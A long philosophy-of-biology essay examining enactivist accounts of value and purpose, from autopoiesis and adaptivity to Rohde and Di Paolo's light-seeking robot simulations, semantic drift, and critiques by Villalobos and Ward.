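Weber and Varela grant that one can describe the loop of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do. But they hold that the loop also sets up a point of view, relying on Jonas's appeal to our own case. When we watch a bacterium swim away from a repellent chemical, we can recognise in it our own wish to go on living. Such recognition is good evidence about people, and perhaps about dogs, but it is weak evidence about bacteria, since a wheeled robot that backs away from a hot stove can give us the same impression. Weber and Varela could answer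 that the robot does not produce itself. But then their argument depends on self-production, and our experience only suggests how to interpret it.

They think self-production should matter more than other kinds of self-organisation, such as a cycle of reactions that speeds itself up, because only autopoiesis brings into existence an individual that stands in a relation to itself. They take this to be the origin of "concern". On this view, a cell differs from a candle flame, which makes neither its wick nor a boundary. This difference makes the cell a better candidate than the flame for having an interest, but it doesn't show that the cell has one.

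If step 4 holds, Weber and Varela can distinguish a cell's environment (all the physical influences on it) from its world (the environment as the cell evaluates it in maintaining itself). Most of what happens around a bacterium makes no difference to it and so is not part of its world. The rest attracts or repels it. It is then a fact biologists can investigate that sugar is good for the bacterium, but this fact holds only in relation to an organism, and a universe without organisms would contain no meaning.

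Weber and Varela also disagree with Edelman's assumption that evolution specifies an animal's values before birth. They argue that genes influence an organism only as its body interprets them, according to what it currently needs to maintain itself. It is ordinary biology that a cell's chemical state switches some genes on and others off. If "interprets" means anything more than this, the claim presupposes the meaning that self-production was supposed to explain.

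The four steps apply directly only to single cells. Weber and Varela hold that a frog or a person is not a self-producing unit in quite the same way, and that its autonomy and sense-making depend on its nervous system. Sense-making is the enactive term for how a system evaluates what it encounters by the effect on its continued existence. Weber and Varela leave the details to other works, and their suggestion does not cover plants, which have no nervous system but can still be harmed by frost.

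### Varela's change of mind

In 1973 Varela and Maturana called living systems purposeless and treated purpose as something the observer ascribes to them. In a 2002 paper, Varela and Weber called teleology an empirical feature of the organism. Thompson, who had worked with Varela for years, found it strange that the paper neither mentions nor explains this change.

In June 1999 Thompson asked Varela by e-mail whether he still held his old view, given Jonas's argument that we can recognise something as living only if we recognise it as purposive. Varela answered that he was "still quite suspicious" of the appeal to teleology and preferred to speak of sense-making. Thompson was not satisfied, because sense-making is arguably teleological itself. By December Varela had accepted what he called a "full fledged teleology", one that belongs to living activity and needs no source beyond it. Thompson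 suspects that Varela's terminal illness contributed to the change.

Thompson also tries to reconcile the two positions. On his reading, Maturana and Varela were right that the definition of a self-producing organisation contains no purpose, and the later Varela was right that purpose arises when an actual cell interacts with its environment. These claims are compatible, but accepting both means rejecting another of Maturana and Varela's principles, that whatever appears only when an observer considers a system together with its surroundings belongs to the observer's description. A cell's interaction with its environment appears only in that way, so Varela could not place purpose in the interaction and keep this principle. He must have given it up, although he never said so.

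### All or nothing

Weber and Varela write that a living thing applies a "ubiquitous scale of value" to the world. A scale needs more than two positions, and it is not clear that self-production can provide them, because a cell either produces itself or has stopped doing so. Thompson accepted this in 2004 when he argued that any living being is adapted as long as it has not disintegrated, which would make a starving bacterium as well adapted as a well-fed one.

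Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, agreed that value is rooted in self-maintenance but denied that self-production alone is enough for sense-making. A self-producing system may be robust, meaning that it survives some disturbances. Suppose a cell's membrane tears, and the steady production of new membrane happens to close the gap. The cell survives, but it would have made the same amount of membrane without the tear. It does not treat the tear as a change for the worse, and could not, because self-production alone provides only a distinction between continuing and falling apart.

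The usual example of the swimming bacterium hides this problem, because the bacterium does more than produce itself. It compares the sugar concentration around it now with that of a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. Di Paolo corrected this by treating the extra capacity as a separate requirement, which he called adaptivity.

### Viability and adaptivity

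Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity relies on the concept of viability. A system is viable while it is within the conditions under which it can continue to exist. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, trace the usual way of picturing viability to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Each variable that an organism's life depends on, such as its temperature or its store of food, has its own axis, so every possible state of the organism is a point in the resulting space. The points at which it can go on living form a region. An animal that grows colder while its food runs out moves towards the boundary of this region, and it dies if it crosses. The boundary need not be a simple box, since a well-fed animal can survive more cold than a hungry one.

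Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. Under this definition, when the system's states are close enough to the boundary of viability, it distinguishes tendencies that will bring them nearer to the boundary from those that will take them further away, and acts accordingly. It turns the approaching tendencies into receding ones, or at least brings them closer to that, so its future states do not reach the boundary while still heading outwards.

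An adaptive system can still die, since it needs the capacity to react only in some circumstances. It has to react before it crosses the boundary of the viable region, while it can still do something, but it need not react when it is far from danger. Barrett argues that, because of this last point, whatever a system does far from the boundary does not seem to count as behaviour under Di Paolo's own definition, which is hard to accept in the case of a well-fed cat playing with string.

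### Three cells and a store of sugar

Take a cell that stores 10 units of sugar and burns 1 unit a minute to keep itself in repair. It falls apart when the store is empty, so the boundary of viability lies at zero. If S is the store, b the rate of burning and s the supply from outside, the time the cell has left is

T = S / (b − s),

as long as it burns more than it receives. Now put one such cell in plain water, another in a patch that supplies half a unit a minute, and a third in a toxin that doubles the rate of burning.

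| Surroundings | Supply per minute | Burned per minute | Change in store per minute | Time left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain water | 0 | 1 | −1 | 10 minutes |
| Patch of sugar | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 20 minutes |
| Toxin | 0 | 2 | −2 | 5 minutes |

After four minutes the cells have 6, 8 and 2 units left. All three are still producing themselves, so by the standard of bare self-production they are equally alive, and each stays alive until its store runs out. The cell in the toxin will run out in one minute, but it carries on exactly as before.

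An adaptive cell would respond to whether its store is rising or falling. Suppose it starts swimming when its store falls to 5 units, and swimming doesn't drain the store any faster. In the toxin, the store reaches that level after two and a half minutes. If the cell needs another minute to get clear, it has 3 units left when it reaches fresh surroundings. Suppose these are a rich patch that supplies 1.5 units a minute. The cell burns only 1, so its store begins to grow and it stops swimming. It has turned a tendency towards the boundary into a tendency away from it.

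If the cell had reached only the poorer patch, its 3 units would have lasted another six minutes. That is better than the toxin, but the store would still be falling. A cell that registered only whether its store was rising or falling could not tell the poorer patch from the toxin. To treat the patch as an improvement, it would also have to register how fast the store was falling. Di Paolo strictly requires only that a cell distinguish approaching the boundary from receding from it, so a full scale of better and worse requires somewhat more than his minimum.

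Barandiaran and Egbert later proposed a way to measure such differences. They thought a simple boundary was too crude a norm because it left no room for a failure from which the system can recover. Their computer model couples a minimal metabolism to a mechanism for climbing a chemical gradient. Besides a viable region, they found a region in which the system still exists but tends to die unless its surroundings change. They call this region precarious, which is a narrower use of the word. All three cells above are in it, since each burns more sugar than it receives.

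For any state in that region, Barandiaran and Egbert define the normative field as how much conditions would have to change to make the system viable again. The supply would have to rise by half a unit a minute for the cell in the patch, by 1 unit for the cell in water, and by 2 for the cell in the toxin. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects go in the required direction. Barandiaran has since used the same measure to sort failures. A pump for removing the toxin would be subfunctional if it worked too slowly, malfunctional if it drew more toxin in, and nonfunctional if it made no difference.

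These figures complicate Di Paolo's argument. We can calculate them without supposing that the cells detect anything, so conditions can be better or worse even for a cell that merely produces itself. If value means being good or bad for a system, then the toxin is already bad for that cell, even though the cell does not appraise it. Di Paolo could answer that the standard belongs to whoever calculates the figures, and becomes the cell's own only when the cell acts on it. This is a reasonable test of whose standard it is, but it suggests that value, unlike sense-making, may not require adaptivity.

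### Without a designer or an ancestor

The account no longer needs a designer, because the cell's boundary of viability depends on how fast its components decay and how fast it can replace them. Even if a chemist had assembled the cell hoping it would die quickly, sugar would still prolong its life, and the cell would still swim out of the toxin. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, contrast this with machines, arguing that a system that cannot regenerate its own constitution can only follow the laws contained in its design, however flexible or lifelike its performance.

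The account also does not require an organism to have ancestors, so on this view starvation would be bad for the frog made by lightning from its first minute. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse Millikan's order of explanation. They hold that selection favoured a trait because it already did something for the organism, and that the trait's norm does not come from having been selected. This is plausible for a heart or a stomach, but it works less well for the Pacific salmon, which swims upriver to spawn and die. By the standard of self-maintenance, the journey is bad for the fish. That may be right, but it does not explain why so much of the fish's body works towards the journey, and selection can explain this.

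The norm may not depend on a cell's ancestry, but the cell's ability to tell which way it is heading, and so to follow the norm, probably does. The cell in the example responded to its own store of sugar, but real bacteria often respond to something else. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly metabolise, and is not attracted to some that it metabolises readily. Its receptors respond to certain molecules at its surface, whether or not these feed it. In the bacterium's normal surroundings these molecules are a fair guide to nourishment, and the obvious explanation is that selection favoured receptors that responded to molecules found with food.

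That dependence may not have held at the origin of life. *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms* (Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues, 2023) describes viability-based behaviour, in which a simple entity regulates its environment in response to its own health, and proposes that the antecedents of life already did this. If this is right, something like adaptivity came before the first organisms, and it need not have arisen after self-production, even though Di Paolo treats it as an addition to self-production.

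The step from regulation to value requires a larger assumption, that what a self-producing, adaptive system works against is bad for it. We can describe both self-production and adaptivity without the words "good" and "bad", provided that "distinguishing" a falling store from a rising one means only that the two set off different reactions. Barrett questions whether precariousness gives a system any ground for valuing itself positively. He thinks it yields at most a negative norm, against states that depart from viability.

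Jonas would probably not have thought that adaptivity closed the gap. Weber and Varela report that he was reluctant to accept cybernetic theory because he thought regulation alone did not go far enough in describing an organism, and adaptivity is a form of regulation. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low also distinguishes a falling charge from a rising one and acts before the battery runs out. Di Paolo can exclude the robot because it does not produce itself. But this works only if self-production gives a system something to lose, and the enactive account still relies on Jonas for that claim.

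## The light-seeking robots and the argument against a priori semantics, 2006 to 2010

If value depends on how a whole system keeps itself going, no single part of a brain or robot can contain it. But brains have groups of cells whose activity changes when something important happens to the animal, and Edelman took such cells to be value systems. In 2006 Rohde and Di Paolo asked what we can infer from such a correlation. They evolved a simulated robot in which the activity of one neuron closely matched the robot's success, then examined how the match came about.

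### An agent that estimates its own success

The simulated robot is a disc four units across, with two wheels and two light sensors. The sensors are either on or off, so they don't indicate how bright or how far away a light is. A light within about 30 degrees of straight ahead turns both sensors on, a light further to one side turns on only the sensor on that side, and a light directly behind turns on neither. A small network of artificial neurons connects the sensors to the motors. Another neuron produces a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the robot's estimate of how well it is doing. In the first experiment, this number does not affect the robot's behavior.

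Rohde and Di Paolo left the design of the network to artificial evolution. They tested a population of 30 networks, kept the best third, and filled the next generation with altered copies of them. In each test the robot faced four to six lights, one after another, at random angles and between 40 and 120 units away. They measured its closeness to a light as 1 − d/d₀, where d is the present distance and d₀ the distance when the light appeared. For example, a robot that starts 100 units away and comes within 25 has a closeness of 0.75. The score for each test was

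F = F_D × F_E + 0.001 × F_D.

F_D measures how close the robot got to the lights over the whole test. F_E measures how much better the robot's estimate tracked its closeness, and changes in that closeness, than a constant guess would have. Because the two are multiplied, a robot scores well only if it does both tasks well. The tiny second term gave early generations some credit for approaching lights before any robot could estimate anything.

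The robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed in detail had no neurons between its sensors and its outputs, and almost no memory. Its movement and its estimate therefore depended on which sensors were on at that moment.

| Sensors on | Movement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | About 0 |
| Right only | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 |
| Both | Almost straight, drifting slightly right | About 0.5 |
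| Left only | Turn to the left | About 0.8 |

This makes no sense as a rule for judging success, since a light on the left is no closer than a light on the right. Yet the estimate tracked the robot's closeness to the light remarkably well because of how the robot moves.

When a new light appears, the robot turns right until its left sensor comes on. That sensor stays on for the rest of the approach, so if it is off, the robot has not found the light yet, and an estimate of 0 is about right. With both sensors on, the robot drives almost straight but drifts slightly to the right, so the light moves left in its field of view until the right sensor goes off. The robot then turns left until the right sensor comes back on, and drives on. The light's direction changes faster as the robot gets closer, so these straight stretches get shorter. When the robot reaches the light, it circles anticlockwise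 with only its left sensor on.

So the closer the robot is, the smaller the share of each period its right sensor is on. If both sensors are on for four-fifths of a period and only the left one is on for the rest, the average estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. If both are on for only a fifth of the period, the average is 0.74. The robot gets a gradual estimate of distance from two on-off sensors, as long as it moves in exactly this way.

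People can do something similar. Di Paolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Lenay in which blindfolded people wore a light sensor on one forefinger and felt a single on-off signal on the skin. With the wrist held still, they could find only the general direction of a lamp, but when they could move the wrist, they also learned to perceive the lamp's distance.

In one test, the robot's estimate of its closeness to the light differed from the measured closeness. The light moved and happened to land within range of the left sensor, so the robot started its approach at once. Its closeness had dropped to zero by definition, but its estimate was fairly high. Rohde and Di Paolo call this "justified optimism" and consider the estimate a better measure than their own. But the estimate was an error if the neuron stood for the robot's present closeness, which is what they had selected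 it to track, and correct if the neuron stood for the prospect of arriving soon. The network doesn't determine which of these the neuron stood for, just as the frog's optic nerve doesn't determine whether its signal stands for flies or for food.

### When the signal guides the behaviour

In a second experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo gave the neuron the role that a value system has in Edelman's theory. They kept its connections fixed and let evolution change only the strengths of the three connections from the sensors to the motors. They also replaced the score F with the neuron's estimate, so that the robots with the highest estimates had the most descendants. Light-seeking quickly got worse, although these strengths had changed very little. After 50 generations the robot avoided the light, moving around it in a large circle. If the estimate had measured how well the robot sought light, light-seeking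 should have stayed the same or improved.

This happens because the rule in the table gives the highest estimate when the left sensor is on and the right one is off. A robot that approaches the light spends much of its time with both sensors on, which gives an estimate of 0.5. A robot that keeps its distance and circles with the light on its left can maintain an estimate of 0.8 the whole time, so selection for a high estimate favours circling.

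Rohde and Di Paolo call what happened to the neuron semantic drift, a change in what a signal stands for caused by a change in the body or behaviour around it. The neuron responded to the two sensors in the same way throughout, but its output of 0.8 at first occurred when the robot had reached the light and later when it was circling at a distance. The drift also feeds itself, because the signal changes the behaviour, which changes what the signal coincides with, and the signal then guides the next change.

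They also evolved robots in which the estimating neuron could connect to other neurons, and in some of these, light-seeking came to depend on it. But the neuron only inverted the signal from the right sensor and passed it on, which helped the robot turn left when the light went out of that sensor's range. A physiologist who recorded from this neuron would find that its activity matched the robot's success, and that the robot could no longer find the light when the neuron was silenced. He might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that he had found a value system. So neither a correlation nor the effects of damage can show that a group of cells in a brain judges how things are going.

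Another comparison helps to explain why the decay was so fast. Robots selected for both tasks sought light less well than robots selected for light-seeking alone. To find out why, Rohde and Di Paolo started from good light-seekers and then selected for estimation too. They held the robots' way of moving fixed in one group and let it keep evolving in the other. On average, the robots with fixed movements did better at both tasks. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, since evolving movements could change to make estimation easier. Instead, good solutions in that group kept deteriorating, apparently because even small changes in movement upset the estimate.

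### How far the simulation goes

Rohde and Di Paolo's robot is an existence proof that a signal can track success and still be useless as a guide. They chose to describe this robot because it was simple and because its way of estimating evolved most often. They do not claim to have modelled a brain, and the simulation does not show how common such signals are in animals.

The set-up also made drift likely, because the robot's sensors were on-off and it could judge distance only through its own movements. If the sensors had responded to brightness, a neuron could have tracked closeness however the robot moved, and selecting for its output would presumably have kept the robot near the light. Also, nobody had selected the neuron for its ability to guide learning, whereas natural selection would soon eliminate a value signal that led animals away from food. The experiment therefore undermines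 the inference from a correlation to a value system, but it leaves open whether natural selection could produce a value system that works.

Rohde and Di Paolo concede part of this. They accept that a value system can work if its surroundings are rigid enough, as in the robot of Verschure and colleagues, whose designers fixed the meaning of the signal. They doubt that this could happen in a living body, whose matter is always changing. In their view, a value system that is part of the loop between body and environment will drift. One that is exempt from change needs a meaning specified in advance and cannot supply new values for situations that the animal's ancestors never met. They conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms.

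This is too strict, because a signal may be stable enough to last a lifetime. The taste cells on a human tongue live for only a week or two on average, yet sugar keeps tasting sweet. So replacing the body's matter need not change what a signal correlates with. Rohde and Di Paolo could reply, no doubt correctly, that the whole body keeps the response to sugar constant. But Edelman could accept this, because he only needed the signal to be reliable, even if its reliability depended on the rest of the body.

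### The argument in steps

Hanne De Jaegher then joined Rohde and Di Paolo in a general argument against built-in values. It appeared as a research report in 2007 and as a book chapter in 2010. Di Paolo and colleagues aim it at explanations of value by evolutionary history, for which they cite Millikan, and at Edelman's value systems. They do not number their premises, and two of the steps below, the third and the fifth, are only implicit in what they write:

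1. The word "value" describes the meaning of an organism's behaviour. It does not name a physical trait, as "blood type" does.
2. A built-in value would have to come before the living, acting organism, either in time or logically. People usually take it to be part of the genetic package.
3. What genes help to build is physical, such as neurons and the connections between them.
4. So if a value is built in, some piece of mechanism must have a meaning before, and independently of, the activity in which the organism uses it.
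5. But what a thing means to an organism depends on what it does to the organism as a whole, and so on the organism's activity.
6. Therefore no value is built in.

Step 4 is the charge of a priori semantics. Di Paolo and colleagues picture such a mechanism as an automatic look-up of meanings. They think looking for value in a mechanism confuses two levels of description, like saying a car's speed is in the gas pedal.

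They accept that water and food are good for almost all animals. But they hold that these facts follow from the kind of system an animal is, and that we should look for them in how the animal interacts with its surroundings. Both sides accept that a newborn calf needs milk before it has done anything to show that need. They disagree only about whether some part of the calf already has the meaning "milk is good".

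The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "value", which can mean either what is good for an organism or the organism's estimate of what is good for it. Step 5 is plausible in the first sense, since milk is good for a calf because of what it does to the calf's body. But Edelman's value systems were supposed to provide an estimate, and a follower of Millikan denies step 5 for estimates. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore need their examples to support step 5.

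### Poison, medicine and sight through touch

Di Paolo and colleagues first imagine an organism in which some mechanism alone determines its values, and a gene makes this mechanism produce the value "food is good". A mutation could then make it produce "poison is good" instead. Poison would have a positive value for the mutant even as it killed the mutant, which they rightly find strange. They argue that a mutation can make poison good for an organism only if it also changes the organism so that it thrives on the poison. But the poison would then be food, and the value would still be "food is good".

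This objection is convincing against the view that being good for an organism consists in setting off a certain signal, but much less so against the view that the signal only estimates what is good. On the second view, the mutant's signal would be false. The same error occurs without any mutation when a dog laps up antifreeze, because the dog responds positively to the sweet taste even though antifreeze can destroy its kidneys.

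The second example is a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug during an illness. Eventually he survives doses that would kill most people, and his metabolism comes to depend on the drug, so that he would die without it. The drug's value has reversed, although his genes are the same. Di Paolo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the changed state of the whole system, since no part of him evolved to assign a value to this drug.

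The example rules out a fixed list of good and bad substances, but not a more general built-in standard, such as keeping the blood within certain limits. If the drug has become necessary for that, it counts as good by the same standard as before. The enactive account also has a standard that stays the same throughout the illness, the patient's continued existence. The reversal may also be only partial. A heavy drinker can die if he stops suddenly, even though alcohol is still damaging his liver.

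The third example comes from Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues, who in 1969 connected a camera to an array of small stimulators that pressed on the skin. With practice, blind people learned to perceive things at a distance through the patterns they felt. Di Paolo and colleagues ask what built-in mechanism could have given a tickle on the skin the meaning of a pattern of light. No gene did so directly, and the nerves of the skin do not have one fixed meaning for life. But the example concerns content, or what a stimulus represents, and has little bearing on what is good or bad for the wearer. It is also compatible with a built-in capacity to learn new meanings. Shea's version of teleosemantics already allows that learning can create functions, so he would expect a result like this.

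### A signal can be wrong about what is good

In all three examples, what is good for an organism differs from what some part of it was, or might have been, built to signal. Di Paolo and colleagues think this refutes their opponents' view, because they take their opponents to assume that the two match. But teleosemantics was designed to explain how the two can differ, as when a frog snaps at a lead pellet.

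The comparison with the car can be reversed in the same way. Speed is not in the gas pedal, but a car also has a speedometer, a separate part that measures how fast the whole car is going. Many speedometers count wheel turns, so if the owner fits larger wheels, the speedometer will show too low a speed even though nothing inside it has changed. We would ordinarily say that it has become inaccurate, not that it now accurately measures something else.

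Something very similar happened to the light-seeking robot. Rohde and Di Paolo had selected its neuron because it tracked closeness to the light, but after the 50 generations of the second experiment, the neuron's high output no longer corresponded to closeness. They describe this as a change of meaning. A follower of Millikan could say instead that the meaning stayed the same and the signal became false. This view has the advantage of explaining why anyone would count the result as a failure, since a signal that had simply come to mean "the light is on my left" would have been correct throughout. But the signal got its original meaning because two researchers selected for it, so any standard that meaning sets is theirs.

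Di Paolo and colleagues themselves rely on the distinction between estimate and fact. They imagine a bacterium that swims up a gradient of saccharin as it would up one of sugar. The saccharin does not feed it, but they hold that the bacterium has given significance to a sign, and they describe it as deceived. For the bacterium to be deceived, its estimate must differ from what is good for it. We can then describe the mutant that swims towards poison in the same terms, so there is nothing strange about it.

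The argument works against some versions of the built-in view, including any that defines what is good for an organism by the output of one of its parts, and the view of designers who say that a robot knows what is good for it because they labelled a circuit "value". It does not refute Edelman's claim about animals, but it shows that he must explain how value signals stay reliable while the body changes. Nor does it refute Millikan's theory of content, on which the semantics is a priori for the newborn frog but not for its lineage.

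### A definition of value

Di Paolo and colleagues propose defining the value of a situation as the extent to which it affects the viability of a certain kind of process. The process must sustain itself, be precarious, and generate an "identity", by which they mean that it forms a network of processes that each depend on at least one other in the network, as a cell's metabolism and membrane depend on each other.

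The definition does not mention adaptivity, which Di Paolo and colleagues require only for appraising value. So they accept that a toxin is bad even for a cell that produces itself but is not adaptive.

The definition does well on the test of identification, since a chemist can find out which processes depend on which others without using any value terms. But it may also include a candle flame. Heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat, so each process depends on the others, and by this definition a draught would be bad for the flame. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, accept that a self-sustaining cycle of chemical reactions meets the condition of closure. They add that building a physical body also seems to matter, and that the definition may have to change to include this.

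The breadth is partly deliberate, because Di Paolo and colleagues want to allow for values that do not come from metabolism. Varela had already described the immune and nervous systems as maintaining identities of their own, in addition to that of each cell. Following Jonas, Di Paolo and colleagues also rank living things by mediacy, the distance between a need and its satisfaction. A sulphur bacterium survives without oxygen in marine sediment by adjusting its own chemistry. A bacterium that swims towards sugar changes its relation to its surroundings, so they credit it with a minimal form of agency. Animals can desire or fear something far away. Human beings can make images, including images of themselves, and can tell truth from falsehood. As mediacy increases, what a sign can mean depends less on the body's immediate needs.

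### The smoker

When one body has several sources of value, those values can conflict. If a person takes an overdose of sleeping pills in order to die, their body will still fight to stay alive. In an autoimmune disease, part of the body attacks the rest, to the patient's dismay. Di Paolo and colleagues use such cases against Andreas Weber, who seemed to suggest in 2003 that every value ultimately derives from survival. They also argue that metabolism may explain how addiction works, but it does not follow that smoking is about survival in the way breathing is.

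This seems right, but it is hard to say what their definition implies about the smoker. A cigarette makes his body less viable, so its value for his body is negative. If it also has a positive value, some other self-sustaining process must benefit. The obvious candidate is the habit itself, since each cigarette relieves the craving for a while and helps bring it back. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) discusses whether habits may be autonomous identities of a higher kind, beyond the self of the organism.

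If they are, the cigarette is good for the habit and bad for the body, but the smoker wants to know whether it is good for him. Under the definition, each process has its own values, but there is no way to weigh them against each other. We could say that the smoker is the whole that contains both, but this whole would need a viability of its own, and it is not clear how that would differ from the survival of his body. If it doesn't differ, Weber was right after all. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that they do not know how different values come together in a single self, which is a considerable gap in a theory meant to explain for whom things are good or bad.

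### The robot with swapped sensors

Di Paolo and colleagues offer an older robot, which Di Paolo described in 2000, as a first step towards a model of sense-making. It replicates, in a very simple form, the experience of a person who slowly gets used to wearing spectacles that swap left and right. Like the robot of 2006, it is a simulated two-wheeled agent that evolved to approach a series of lights, but each of its neurons also has a target range of activity. When a neuron's activity leaves this range, its connections change until the activity returns to it. The idea comes from Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewired itself until its variables were stable. Di Paolo selected robots that both approached the lights and kept their neurons within range.

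He then swapped the left and right sensors. At first the robot moved away from every light. In most cases this drove its neurons out of their ranges, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robot approached lights again, with its sensors still swapped. None of its ancestors had experienced such a swap.

Each neuron responds only to its own activity, yet the whole robot's behaviour recovers. No separate part of the robot judges whether it is doing well, and it receives no reward during its lifetime for reaching the light. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that light has a positive value for this robot, and that the robot constructs the meaning of its sensors as it interacts with the light. They contrast this with the a priori semantics of value systems, which need protection against semantic drift.

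The recovery is good evidence that a sensor's meaning need not be fixed in advance, since the left sensor guided the robot one way before the swap and another way afterwards. But it doesn't show that the value of light was open too. The neurons could have settled back into their ranges while the robot did something else. They settled when it approached the light because stable activity was connected to light-seeking, and Di Paolo and Iizuka write that this connection was "established during evolution". They add that only some of the evolved robots had it. So evolution had fixed the value of light for the robot before its life began, without placing that value in any one part.

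A designer also chose what this evolution selected for. Di Paolo and Iizuka illustrate how much that choice can matter with work by Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey from 2002. Their robots had to find a hidden goal with the help of a lamp, which stood next to the goal in half of the trials and far away in the other half. A robot could do well by learning which kind of trial it was in. But over all the trials the lamp was uncorrelated with the goal, so the robots evolved to ignore it and found the goal about half the time. Tuci, Quinn and Harvey then made the lamp matter to the robots by giving extra credit in the early generations for approaching it. The robots came to respond to the lamp, and later generations learned to use it even after the extra credit had stopped.

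Di Paolo and Iizuka are more cautious about such robots than the claim about the value of light would suggest. They hold that if a designer specifies a system that cannot constitute itself, its goals belong to the designer. They illustrate this with a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, or the reverse, depending on an on-off signal from outside. At its best, the agent did this correctly in over 85 per cent of cases. They then had a small circuit inside the agent produce the signal, based partly on the circuit's own rhythm and partly on sensor input. The agent now seemed to choose its own goals, and an observer might have called it capricious. But as they point out, the circuit could just as well have worked by remote control from another room, so putting it inside the agent did not make the goals the agent's own.

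The robot with swapped sensors avoids this fault, because no circuit in it controls the rest. Di Paolo and Iizuka think such models are a better way to study autonomy, but they distinguish a model of autonomy from an instance of it and do not claim to have built an instance. The robot also does not meet the definition of value that Di Paolo and colleagues propose in the same chapter. When a neuron leaves its target range, its connections change, but it does not run down or fall apart, and the robot would go on existing even if the connections never stopped changing. The target range is therefore not a boundary of viability, and the light does not help keep the robot in existence. If Di Paolo had selected robots whose neurons were stable only in the dark, a robot of the same build would presumably have gone back to avoiding the light after the swap, and it would have been no worse off.

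## Whether the norm belongs to the system or to its observer, from 2009

If the light-seeking robot never left the dark, only the experimenter's plans would fail. Enactive theorists hold that a starving cell is different, because starvation is bad for the cell itself. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward doubted that enactive theorists had shown this. Their paper *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with Maturana's theory, from which it descends. Both describe the same circular processes in living things but reach opposite conclusions about purpose.

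### Maturana's cell

Varela came to accept purpose in nature, but Maturana never did. His later writings rely on a principle he called structural determinism, which holds that whatever a system does depends on how it is built at that moment. An outside event can therefore trigger a change in the system but cannot specify the change. For example, pressing a button starts a tape recorder, but the recorder's construction determines what happens next. Thompson had contrasted living things, which determine themselves, with cash machines, which people control from outside. Maturana's principle rules out this contrast, since a cash machine determines its own changes as much as a bacterium does. On this view, a bacterium that turns towards sugar does what its structure makes it do, and it is the biologist who adds that it does so "for its own sake".

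The argument from structural determinism is too weak to rule out norms. An irregular heartbeat follows from the heart's structure as strictly as a regular one does, yet we can still ask whether it is a failure. Structural determinism rules out a norm that acts on the cell as an extra force alongside the chemical ones, but an enactive theorist need not believe in such a force.

What a bacterium senses and how it moves depend on each other. Thompson held that this loop gives the bacterium a perspective on its surroundings. Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop, unlike an arrow, has no beginning or end and doesn't point anywhere. We usually describe the loop as an organism acting on its environment, but we could just as well start with the environment. They suspect that we prefer the first description because we stand in the environment ourselves, between the animal's movements and its senses.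 Maturana even wrote that for a living system in its operation "there is no inside or outside". He was referring to the loop of sensing and moving, not denying that a cell has a membrane.

An enactive theorist can answer that a bacterium's body responds to only a few of the things around it, and these make up its world. Villalobos and Ward compare this with a candle. The flame depends on oxygen or some other gas that supports burning, while argon and carbon dioxide do not sustain it. It is also circular, since its heat releases the vapour that keeps it burning. Yet nobody thinks the flame seeks or values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward conclude that enactive theorists still have to explain why circularity and selective response should yield purpose together when neither does so alone. Their example supports a stronger conclusion. If the flame has both features but no purpose, the two together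 are not enough to produce purpose.

The argument is less effective against Di Paolo's version of the enactive view, because Villalobos and Ward set adaptivity aside. Even if a loop of sensing and moving has no direction, the loss of a cell's sugar does, because it brings the cell closer to stopping regardless of who observes it. But a burning candle also gets closer to its end, so we still need a reason to count a process as going badly when it approaches its end.

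### Two ways to read the appeal to experience

Villalobos and Ward allow that the enactive view may have some other justification. The obvious candidate is Jonas's appeal to our experience of being alive, which he had used against the early cyberneticists, who thought feedback could explain purpose. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2022) reconstructs the argument from a 1952 essay. If a torpedo has a human pilot, the purpose of hitting the ship belongs to the pilot. If engineers replace the pilot with an automatic regulator, the regulator has no purpose, and Jonas sees no reason why the purpose should pass to the torpedo as a whole. He concludes that feedback can't account for need or interest. We know about these because we are living bodies, which is also how we can tell that organisms exist "for the sake of themselves".

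In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, Villalobos and Ward (2016) call this anthropomorphism. They argue that science does not allow unexplained purposes in nature, so enactive theorists must either give up the inference from human experience or describe a kind of science that permits it. The commentary *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* replies that enactive theorists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. Another, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, objects that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the charge can be turned against Villalobos and Ward's own position.

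The appeal to experience is also ambiguous. It may mean that we learn about purpose through experience. People knew hot from cold by touch long before they had thermometers, and without that experience they might never have formed the idea of temperature. But a stone's temperature does not consist in anyone's feeling it. Similarly, hunger may have taught us what a need is, but a bacterium's need for sugar consists in facts about its metabolism. This account is not circular, but it requires someone to say what those facts are, just as physicists had to say what temperature is. Otherwise we could never check whether we had recognised a need or only imagined one.

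The appeal may instead mean that experience makes purpose real. Jonas often writes this way, for example in claiming that there is no teleology without inwardness. If the experience belongs to the human observer, so does the purpose, and the bacterium has none of its own. If it belongs to the bacterium, we have assumed a subject in the thing whose values we were trying to explain. Jonas's inwardness includes a concern for one's own continued existence, so this explanation of value starts from something that already values. One could avoid the circle by identifying experience differently, for instance by a certain kind of nervous system, but then bacteria and plants would probably have no values.

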